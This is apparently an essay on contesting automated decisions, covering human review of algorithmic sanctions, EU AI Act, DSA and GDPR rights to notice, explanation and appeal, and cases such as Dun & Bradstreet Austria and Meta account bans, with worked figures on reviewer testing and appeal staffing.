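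In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq finds no general justification for such a right. He considers accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harmful effects on others. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would address problems of due process, privacy and discrimination in the machine itself.

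Decisions by real officials can depend heavily on which official makes them, which is a problem for defenders of human decisions. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, examines American asylum cases, where an applicant's life might depend on the result. In the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

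*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted which defendants would miss a court date if released before trial. The study estimated that using the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These results come from a simulation, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges may also care about things the algorithm did not predict, such as the effect of detention on a family.

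Errors are also easier to catch and correct when officials make them inconsistently. If one official in ten misreads a rule, a person may get a better official on review, and colleagues may notice the difference. Software that applies the rule wrongly gives everyone the same wrong result, as happened in Colorado. Huq's right would address this, but only for someone who can find out whether the software is well calibrated. Few operators publish calibration figures, and a single driver or benefit claimant cannot calculate them.

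Whether adding a person helps probably depends on what remains to be decided. Measuring a car's speed takes no judgment, so a driver gains little from having an official repeat the measurement. Deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive, or whether a musician should lose ten years of recordings over one upload, takes judgment about facts the software's designers may not have anticipated. A person can help with such decisions if the organisation gives them the chance.

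### Turning Article 14 of the AI Act into checks

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face-recognition camera, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

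These postponed duties set no minimum time or error rate, but an organisation can turn them into checks of its own.

| Check | What the organisation should have | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers who can lift the sanction themselves | Only overrides need a manager's approval |
| Information | The evidence, the reason for the flag and the person's history | Reviewers see a score and a button |
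| Time per case | Enough time to read a typical file | The daily quota leaves less |
| Override rate | Figures for each rule and each reviewer | Almost no overrides, but many successful appeals |
| Seeded errors | Regular tests with flags known to be wrong | Reviewers approve most of them |

Time is the easiest part of a review to measure. A reviewer who must clear 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. Ten seconds may be enough to see whether a driver is holding a phone, but not to read a year of trips. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in a ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna replied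 that the process covers simple, low-cost tests and speeds up payment.

It also helps if reviewers look at the evidence and record their own view before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that designs like this, which make people think first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, so an organisation that chooses software based on reviewers' preferences may choose the wrong design.

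### A reviewer who is 95% accurate and useless

Suppose the software flags 1,000 accounts and 50 of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who approves every flag is right in 950 cases, or 95%, but catches none of the errors. A second reviewer reads the files and overturns 80 flags, of which 40 were wrong and 40 were right. A third overturns 80 flags at random. In the last row of the table, a wrongful ban counts as nine times as bad as a missed violation, which is the ratio behind Marta's threshold of 0.90.

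| | Approves everything | Reads the files | Overturns 80 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Correct flags overturned | 0 of 950 | 40 of 950 | 76 of 950 |
| Override rate | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Cost of remaining errors | 450 | 130 | 490 |

An organisation can't use accuracy to tell the reviewer who reads the files from the one who approves everything, although the first prevents 40 wrongful bans. The override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is reading carefully or choosing at random. A manager who sets a target of 8% overrides might get the third reviewer, who does more harm than one who never overrules anything. The organisation has to know which flags were wrong, so it can mix in cases whose answers it already knows.

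Airports test security staff with software that inserts pictures of weapons into some X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices. A platform could test the people who approve its penalties with old cases in which an appeal revealed a mistake, changing the names and other details. It has to make sure that approving a test case doesn't penalize a real person.

With one test case for every 50 real ones, a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day would see about 30 in three weeks. If the reviewer catches 24 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank reviewers but precise enough to identify one who approves everything. A reviewer who catches none of 30 almost certainly catches fewer than one wrong flag in ten.

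The test cases should also stay rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer tested on a batch in which half the flags are wrong will therefore catch a larger share of the errors than on an ordinary day. Improving the software can also make reviewers worse at catching its errors, because they get used to it being right.

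Some test files should lack the evidence needed to decide, as Marta's did before she sent her invoice. The reviewer should then ask the person for the missing evidence, and the review screen needs a button for that next to "approve" and "reject".

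## Giving notice and reasons a person can use

People can supply missing evidence only if they know what they have to answer. Marta had to guess from the email she received. A usable notice would have told her what the marketplace thought she had done, which rule that broke, what the evidence was, what part software played, what the penalty was, and how to appeal and by when.

### Rewriting a one-line notice

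Suppose the marketplace had sent Marta a single line: "Your account doesn't follow our rules, so we have closed it." A full notice could read like this:

> On 4 March we permanently closed your seller account and withheld €2,300 from your earlier sales. We believe the radio you listed on 3 March (listing 48213) is a counterfeit. Section 4 of our seller terms bans goods that carry a maker's badge without the maker's permission, and lets us close an account after one such listing. Our software flagged the badge in your third photograph because it resembles badges on known counterfeits, and the software also closed your account. No employee has looked at your case, and nobody reported you. If the radio is genuine, an invoice or a photograph of the serial number would help to show that. You can appeal until 4 September through the link below, which works without logging in. An employee will read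 your appeal. You can also go to an independent dispute body or to court.

| Part of the notice | What Marta can do with it |
|---|---|
| The act, with the listing and date | Check that the listing is hers and that nobody else was using her account |
| The rule | Argue that it doesn't cover restored radios with their original badges |
| The evidence | Show where the badge came from |
| The part software played | Ask for a person to look at the case, and rely on Article 22 of the GDPR |
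| The penalty | Argue that it is too heavy for one listing, even if the radio is a fake |
| The route and deadline | Send the right document to the right place in time |

The notice leaves out the score and the threshold, which would help a counterfeiter but not Marta. It does mention the badge, and a counterfeiter may respond by photographing the next radio from the other side. But an honest seller who isn't told about the badge won't know what to disprove, and buyers would probably distrust a famous radio with no visible badge.

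The marketplace already has the listing number, the rule and the photograph on record, so it doesn't need staff to write such notices. It should fill them in from that record rather than ask a language model for reasons afterwards. The model could generate a reason that played no part in the decision, and Marta could waste her appeal disproving it.

### The statement of reasons under the DSA

The one-line notice would breach the DSA. Article 17 requires hosting services, which include marketplaces and social networks, to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote content, stop payments, or suspend or close an account. Unlike the rules on repeat offenders in Article 23, it makes no exception for small firms. The user must have the statement by the time the restriction takes effect, and it must include at least:

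- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and in which countries it applies;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including whether it followed a report;
- whether the platform used software to find the content or to take the decision;
- the law or the contract term that the content breaks, and why;
- the ways to seek redress, such as the platform's own complaints system, an out-of-court body or a court.

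The statement must be specific enough for the user to use those routes effectively. The platform does not have to provide one if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive commercial material posted in bulk.

Platforms can probably meet the requirement about software with a standard sentence, and the article does not require them to disclose a score. The duty to state the facts helps Marta more, because a platform that knows which listing led to the closure can hardly claim it could not be more specific.

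A notice can also expose the person who reported a violation. In the Oversight Board's June case, a journalist had complained about a user who threatened her, and naming her as the source could have put her in more danger. Article 17 lets a platform identify that person only when strictly necessary. Identifying them is rarely necessary when the evidence is a post, since the platform can cite the post itself.

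People whose report is the only evidence are harder to protect. If a passenger accuses a driver of threatening her, the driver can identify her from the date and route of the trip, but without those details he can't give his side or point to a recording. The company could have a reviewer question the passenger first, then tell the driver which trip the accusation is about but withhold her name and contact details. If even that would be dangerous, someone independent should see the full accusation and test it on the driver's behalf.

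### Access requests and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 15 of the GDPR also applies to banks, employers and benefits agencies, which Article 17 does not cover. It lets people ask for the data an organisation holds on them and, if software alone made a significant decision about them, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to reply, so an access request is a poor substitute for a notice when an appeal is due in two weeks.

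In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered how much information is "meaningful". A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the score was good, so she had even less idea why the company had refused her.

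An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency gave CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered the existing explanation sufficient. CK went to court again. This time the court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to provide:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
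- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether it was telling the truth.

In a February 2025 ruling, the Court of Justice put more emphasis on whether the person can understand the explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Giving them the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been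 different.

Such an explanation would let CK notice that the agency had the wrong address for her, but probably not that it had made a mistake in the formula. A statistician could use the expert's list to recalculate the score and find either error, but few people will hire one to get a €10 phone contract. An organisation could give everyone a short explanation and provide the detailed figures on request.

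Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more because it regarded the details as a trade secret. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access where disclosure would compromise such a secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This stops companies from judging their own claims to secrecy, but it can take a long time. More than five years after the first ruling in her favour, CK was still waiting for a court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

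### How workers have used access requests

Drivers for Uber and Ola used the same article to find out how the companies managed them. In one of the cases that reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023, six Uber drivers had asked for their personal data and for information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, published on netzpolitik.org, reports that the court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated decisions. The drivers could not have got this information from their phones, which show the jobs offered but not the reasons for offering them.

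The Digital Omnibus could make such requests easier to refuse. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* lists protections against "potential abuse of access rights" among the Commission's proposals. An employer could argue that a worker abused the right by using it for a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Employers can't currently refuse a request on that ground. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a dental patient was entitled to a free first copy of their records even if they wanted them for a claim against the dentist.

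Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. In their view, the Uber and Ola drivers would have had to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information the companies already had. This is a forecast by researchers at a trade union institute, and courts might interpret "abuse" more narrowly than they fear.

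The Commission's concern is reasonable, since some people do make huge or repeated requests mainly to put pressure on an opponent, and answering them takes staff time. But a purpose test is a bad way to identify those requests. A driver who asks whether software alone closed his account has a data protection purpose, which is to check whether the company complied with Article 22, but he is also gathering evidence for a dispute. A limit on repeated or excessive requests would deal with the abuse without making him prove his motives.

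The Platform Work Directive would still entitle drivers to written reasons if the Digital Omnibus became law. In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) accepts that the Omnibus would not repeal such protections, but warns that it could leave workers without the additional information they need to use them. A driver might receive a letter alleging fraud but be unable to get the trip data that would refute it. The existing right of access applies until the Omnibus becomes law.

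### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 15's rule on the logic of a decision applies only where software alone made the decision. It may therefore not cover a caseworker's decision to stop a benefit after reading a risk score, if the caseworker really made that decision. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It lets a person ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

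The right covers most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, so it could help a benefit claimant but not Marta. National or EU law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also gives people an explanation but no way to test it.

The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and may already be in force, because the high-risk duties that the EU postponed are in a different chapter. But that chapter also contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an organisation could argue that nobody can use the right until 2 December 2027. People can ask for an explanation in the meantime, though it would be risky to base a case on Article 86 alone.

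### A true explanation that gives no ground for appeal

Someone can understand why an organisation made a decision and still be unable to show that it was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Loomis knew that the program had rated him as high-risk, but this didn't help him argue for a lower score. He couldn't see how the program weighted its inputs, so he couldn't check the score or compare it with those of similar defendants. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.

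Better explanations remove only one of the five obstacles Stewart distinguishes, the lack of an explanation. The other four are having an explanation but no evidence, evidence but nowhere to take it, an appeal but no standards for deciding it, and a successful appeal that changes nothing.

Stewart examined how much evidence matters in 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases with an outcome, the people affected won 101 of the 109 in which they had some evidence about how the system worked, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to people with evidence, who won between 92% and 94% of cases whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. People with a detailed explanation but no evidence lost all four of their cases.

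These figures don't prove that evidence wins cases. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, and judges may order more disclosure when a claim already looks strong, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart classified all the cases alone, and the totals differ slightly between tables. The comparison group has only 11 cases, so two or three different results would change the comparison considerably. The figures better support the idea that a good explanation is not enough, though four cases can't establish that either.

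### When a decision is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define more exactly what a person has to show. Let y be 1 if the person broke the rule and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability of a violation given the facts x, and let τ be the threshold. The organisation doesn't know this probability, and it may have some of the facts wrong. It uses an estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃, and imposes the sanction if

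p̂(x̃) > τ.

The decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from y, for example when the marketplace closes the account of a seller whose radio is genuine. It is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the decision the true probability p(x) would have led to.

If Marta's radio is genuine, the closure was wrong in the normative sense. But if 93% of listings with photographs like hers really are counterfeit, the marketplace applied its threshold correctly to the facts it had, and she needs new facts about the radio to win her appeal. If only 12% are, as in the calibration example, the marketplace also got the probability wrong, and she could win by exposing that fault in the software.

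Common methods of explaining a model rarely prove that it made either kind of error. Suppose the marketplace tells Marta that it would have left her account open if her photograph had been slightly brighter. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. Brightness has nothing to do with whether a radio is genuine, so the software must be wrong about one of the two photographs. But it could be wrong about the brighter one, in which case it was right to flag hers.

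A method called LIME estimates which features push the score up or down in similar cases. Marta might learn that a higher price makes a listing look more counterfeit, which would seem absurd to her because counterfeiters usually charge less than sellers of the genuine product. Even if she is right, this proves only that the model's estimates are inaccurate for some listings like hers. Another method, Anchors, finds conditions that nearly always produce the same result in similar cases, and Freiesleben and colleagues show that it has much the same limitation. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so an organisation could admit these errors and still maintain that it was right about Marta.

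### What counterfactual explanations can support

Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They separate the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the evidence needed to trigger a review, and think that a person contesting a decision needs only enough to trigger a review. The brightness example could meet that standard, since a system that reacts to irrelevant details deserves a review.

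Counterfactuals are most useful when they show that a decision depended on a feature that should not have counted. If a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she has a strong reason to demand a review, whatever else was in her application. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

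Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. The employer could tell the applicant that one more year of experience would have got her the interview, which may be equally true and much less embarrassing. She also cannot rule out discrimination by changing one characteristic at a time, because changing both her race and sex might alter the decision even when changing either alone does not. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

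Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank's records overstate her debts relative to her income. Suppose her real debt-to-income ratio is 30%. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below 40%, she will notice the mistake. If it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may spend two years saving for one. Both explanations are true. The bank could have avoided the problem by showing her the ratio it had on file.

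### Rights to evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the organisation's own standards. Aisha's case is an example of the first, a wrong fact that changes the result when corrected. To find such errors, people need to see their data and rerun the decision with the correct values.

The second is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the marketplace trains 100 models in the same way, varying only these choices, and 70 of them would close Marta's account while 30 would not. Only one answer can be correct for the facts on file, so at least 30 models must be wrong about her. If the marketplace had picked its model at random from the 100, the chance that it was wrong would be at least

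min(0.70, 0.30) = 30%.

That is too much doubt to justify a permanent closure without review. Agreement among models is weaker evidence, because 100 models trained on the same mislabelled photographs can all make the same mistake.

The third is evidence that the model did not use, such as Marta's invoice. Suppose her score of 0.93 is accurate, so the odds that the radio is counterfeit are about 13.3 to 1, and that 60% of sellers with genuine radios can produce a convincing invoice but only 2% of counterfeiters can. The invoice multiplies the odds by 0.02 / 0.60, giving about 0.44 to 1. The probability that the radio is counterfeit falls from 93% to 31%, far below the threshold, even though the software made no mistake with the photographs. Telling Marta in the notice that she can submit an invoice may therefore help her more than a perfect explanation of her score.

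The three researchers argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. Article 22 lets people express their point of view, which should include submitting new facts, and under a recital, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The argument is convincing for new facts and a person's own data, but weaker for comparisons with other models or a chance to test the system, which the GDPR does not mention.

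Stewart would create such a right explicitly. Within 30 days of a decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered copies of their case to the same version of the system and see how the results changed. In one example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It would not have to reveal how the model works, and the applicant would not win automatically.

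Many people would not know what to test. Stewart proposes standard sets of tests and publicly funded help, while Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the system and can ask the right questions. Both would cost money, though perhaps less than the number of decisions suggests. Stewart estimates that Americans dispute about 8 million credit records a year, which is equal to 4% of the 200 million people who use credit.

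### Keeping secrets without ending the appeal

The right to test a system would also help people who want to get round it. Stewart replies that nobody can reconstruct a complex model from 50 attempts, but a counterfeiter only needs to find one photograph that passes. If 5% of altered photographs would pass, the chance of finding at least one in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For fraud detection and abuse prevention, Stewart accepts that direct access is too risky and proposes indirect or delayed access instead.

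| Answer to the secrecy objection | What the person gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure | The rule, the facts and their own data, without the threshold or formula | The organisation chooses what to leave out |
| Disclosure to a court or neutral reviewer | A decision by someone who has seen everything | The person can't answer evidence they haven't seen |
| Delayed disclosure | Full reasons once the risk has passed | The penalty continues in the meantime |

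Partial disclosure is enough for most bans and fines. A driver who sees a photograph of the phone in his hand doesn't need to know how the camera software found it. The organisation should record what it left out and why, so that a reviewer can check whether it was protecting a secret or hiding a weak case.

A neutral reviewer is better when the secret itself is in dispute, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, or when disclosure would endanger a witness. But the reviewer may miss a mistake that the person would have spotted, such as a trip on a day when the driver was in hospital. Stewart suggests using licensed representatives who could see the confidential material, question the person about it and pass on a summary. That would work much better than having a judge read the file alone, but somebody would have to pay the representatives.

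Delaying the reasons works when secrecy matters only for a short time. A bank that suspects a thief has taken over an account can block it at once and explain the details after verifying the owner. In some cases the bank must hold back details, because money-laundering laws forbid it to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities. For content moderation, Stewart proposes a delay of 48 to 72 hours. A marketplace that delays its reasons should hide only the listing meanwhile. The time allowed for an appeal should start only when the reasons arrive.

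## Designing the appeal inside the organisation

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account, an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog when Meta permanently disabled them on 24 September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human after* (2026). TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* reports that she appealed and, minutes later, received a reply saying that the case was closed and she could not appeal again.

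Meta told Ault only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) relays further details from press reports. Ault paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes support, and reached another chatbot, which closed her request. She suspects a hacker because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the closure, and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. Meta has not said publicly which rule it thinks she broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether the closure was a mistake.

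Her case raises most of the choices an organisation faces when it designs an appeal.

| Choice | What Ault reports |
|---|---|
| Can a locked-out person file an appeal and follow it? | She could file one, but had only chatbots to talk to |
| How long does each side have? | Meta answered in minutes and allowed no second appeal |
| Can the person give reasons and evidence? | She had no real chance to explain |
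| Who decides? | She does not know |
| Does the penalty wait? | No, the accounts were already closed |
| What does a successful appeal restore? | Her appeal failed |

### What a right to appeal contains

European law gives people several rights to contest a decision, which differ in how much of the procedure they specify. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves the procedure to the organisation. Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to run an internal complaints system. People have six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform may not decide their complaints solely by automated means. The Platform Work Directive also sets a deadline for the platform's answer.

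An open right like the one in Article 22 can suit a bank, a school or a benefits agency, but it also lets each of them choose the cheapest procedure. A detailed right is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a platform charges for complaints or stops accepting them after a month. But a platform can meet every formal requirement and still employ reviewers who barely read the complaints. Ault lives in Canada, so none of these rights protects her.

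The organisation also has to decide what question the reviewer answers. Suppose Marta's marketplace asks whether the closure was reasonable when the software made it. With a 93% probability that the radio was counterfeit, a reviewer could say yes and reject her appeal. If the question is whether she broke the rule, the reviewer must also consider her invoice, which lowered the probability to 31% in the earlier calculation. An appeal should use the second question, because the first would keep an honest seller off the site for having once looked suspicious. The first might still be useful for judging the software.

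### Access after a lockout

Most services identify people by their login, which a ban takes away. The Oversight Board therefore wants people to still be able to see the reasons for a ban and use the appeal system, for example through a dashboard that shows their past violations and the status of their appeal. They should also be able to download this record. A small organisation could do much of this with a private link in the notice, like the one in Marta's.

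A link is risky if a hacker has taken over the account, because the hacker may also control the email address. In Ault's case, if a hacker had replaced her phone number, a code sent to the number on file would have gone to the hacker. The platform should use contact details added before the first suspicious login, and ask for an identity document only if those fail.

A chatbot can explain the rule, check that a file has uploaded or report how long the queue is, but it must also be able to pass the case to someone who can lift the ban. LatAm Journalism Review reports that the *Gazeta de Vargem Grande*, a small Brazilian newspaper, lost its page and weeks later had still not reached a person at Meta. Its editor wanted to explain that people in the city relied on the page for local news, and a chatbot that only answers support questions can't act on that.

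Meta offers contact with a human agent in two more expensive versions of Meta Verified, at US$149.99 and US$499.99 a month, according to *Meta a supprimé tous ses comptes Facebook et Instagram*. A company can reasonably charge for faster advice on advertising, but charging people to reach someone who can correct the company's own mistake is much harder to defend, because the company would then earn money from its mistakes. The lack of a free route also helps scammers. WMAR-2 News reports that consumer advocates warn that people who offer to recover a disabled account for a fee are often running a scam.

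### Room for reasons and evidence

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over its appeal system. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users could appeal but could not explain why they disagreed or send supporting evidence. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, officials had also received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, and one official said that people with a blocked Facebook page found it very difficult to appeal.

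Without new information, a reviewer can correct only mistakes visible in the original file, such as a toy the software misclassified as a weapon.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box for the user's explanation and accept up to three files, the Brussels Times reports. The company had risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which could have exceeded €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. A Meta spokesperson said that users in the EU would get "more detailed appeal options", according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook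 and Instagram*.

*Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) records that the European Commission had already accepted binding commitments from the marketplace in June 2025, some of them on its internal complaints system. Commitments can change an appeal form sooner than a fine that a company fights in court for years. But the October 2025 findings against Meta were provisional, so they did not settle whether the old form broke the law. Press accounts of the Meta deal don't mention people who lost an appeal because they could not explain themselves. Meta could let them appeal again with the new form.

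Marta could make her case with three files, perhaps the invoice, a photograph of the serial number and a record of the repair. An empty text box is less helpful to people who don't know what matters. The Oversight Board suggests labels for possible exceptions, such as "it's satire", and wants users to see the relevant policy while they write. Many guilty people would probably pick a label too, so the reviewer should use it to decide what to check, without treating it as proof.

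### Meta's claim that people decide

The reports on the commitments don't say who will read the text box. Meta has said since March 2026 that expert teams handle high-impact decisions, including "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". That is hard to reconcile with the refusal of Ault's appeal within minutes. Many public comments to the Oversight Board also described refusals "within moments of submission", often after immediate bans, though the Board calls these accounts anecdotal. According to The Next Web, Meta announced in March that AI would take on more of the appeals work, and months later laid off thousands of employees, including people who did that work.

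Both the statement and the complaints could be accurate. Perhaps a person makes the final decision only in appeals that get past an automated first stage. Some users may have mistaken a closed support request for a rejected appeal. A fast refusal doesn't prove that software made the decision, because a reviewer who is free when the appeal arrives can recognise an obvious violation in seconds. Nor does a slow refusal prove that a person made it. The couple with the English-teaching business waited a week for theirs, but the appeal could have spent that week in a queue before software rejected it.

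Accounts restored after press attention don't settle the question either. According to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*, Meta told a family in Baltimore County "We got this wrong" after a television station intervened. Someone at Meta evidently reached a different result the second time, but the first review could still have involved an employee who was careless or had too little information.

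Meta's internal records could show whether a person reviews appeals against account bans before they are rejected. For each rejected appeal, an independent auditor would need to know when the user filed it, whether an employee opened it before the refusal, how long the file stayed open, what evidence the employee could see, and whether that employee had the power to restore the account. The auditor could start with 100 rejections chosen at random. If 5% of all rejected appeals had been refused without anyone seeing them, the chance that the sample would include none of these would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A second sample should come from refusals issued within five minutes, where an automated decision is most likely.

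Such records, which Uber lacked in Amsterdam, would show only that a person took part, so the auditor should also test the reviewers with bans already known to be wrong.

### How many reviewers an appeal system needs

Suppose a platform bans 1 million accounts a month, 5% of the owners appeal, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. A full-time reviewer has about 130 hours a month for cases after holidays, training and breaks. The platform then needs

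1,000,000 × 0.05 × 20 / 60 / 130 ≈ 128 reviewers.

At €30 an hour, reviewing the appeals costs €500,000 a month, which is €10 per appeal or 50 cents per ban. The platform should include those 50 cents in the cost of each automated ban.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the appeal rate. If clearer notices and a better form raise the rate from 5% to 15%, the platform needs about 385 reviewers, so a manager with a fixed budget may prefer a form that is hard to find. To prevent this, the platform could make the team that runs the detector pay for the resulting appeals, so that the team saves money by making fewer mistakes.

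If a platform has too few reviewers, its queue of appeals keeps growing. With 100 reviewers instead of 128, it can decide 39,000 appeals a month and falls behind by 11,000 each month. After six months, 66,000 people are waiting, and a new appeal takes about seven weeks to reach a reviewer. A malfunction can create a similar backlog in a day. If a faulty update bans an extra million accounts and 5% of their owners appeal, those appeals will take all 128 reviewers a month to decide, so the platform should reverse the whole batch of bans itself.

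The order in which reviewers take appeals also affects how much people lose. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned people are waiting and reviewers can handle 100 a day. A quarter of them lose €80 a day and the others lose €2. If the platform takes them in random order, they wait five days on average and lose about €107,500 in total. If it takes those losing €80 a day first, the total falls to about €34,400, although the others wait a little over a day longer on average. The platform should set priority by harm, not by follower count or paid subscription.

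Platforms can receive far more appeals against removed posts than against bans. TikTok reinstated 8.36 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or about 2.8 million a month. If a person had spent one minute on each, those videos alone would have occupied about 357 reviewers. Published totals like this help with planning, although reversal rates are a poor measure of how many penalties were wrong. For staffing, a platform should also publish how many appeals it received, how many a person decided, and how long the slowest tenth took.

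### A second model as a first stage

The Oversight Board does not consider an appeal effective if the platform puts the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs, even though this would be cheaper. If the marketplace's detector gave Marta's photograph 0.93 on the first run, it will normally give the same score on the second. Some models vary from run to run, but then the result of an appeal depends partly on chance, and a counterfeiter can keep appealing until one attempt succeeds.

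A different model could still be useful at the start of an appeal. It should receive the person's explanation and documents, which the first model did not have. It also needs to make different mistakes from the first model. A second model might wrongly flag only 2% of all genuine sellers, yet wrongly flag 70% of those the first model wrongly flagged, because both learned that old badges are suspicious. The operator should therefore test it on accounts that people have already found to be wrongly banned, since a general accuracy figure would not reveal this problem.

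The most important choice is what the second model may do by itself. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 monthly appeals come from people who broke no rule, and the model may restore accounts but not reject appeals.

| What the second model may do | Appeals left for people | Reviewers needed | Innocent people refused by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 | 128 | 0 |
| Restore accounts | 39,400 | 101 | 0 |
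| Restore accounts and reject appeals | 20,400 | 52 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the model almost immediately restores the accounts of 10,000 innocent people, half of the total, and the organisation needs 27 fewer reviewers. It also restores the accounts of 600 violators, or 2% of them. That may be acceptable for spam, but a person should decide any appeal that involves threats or child exploitation.

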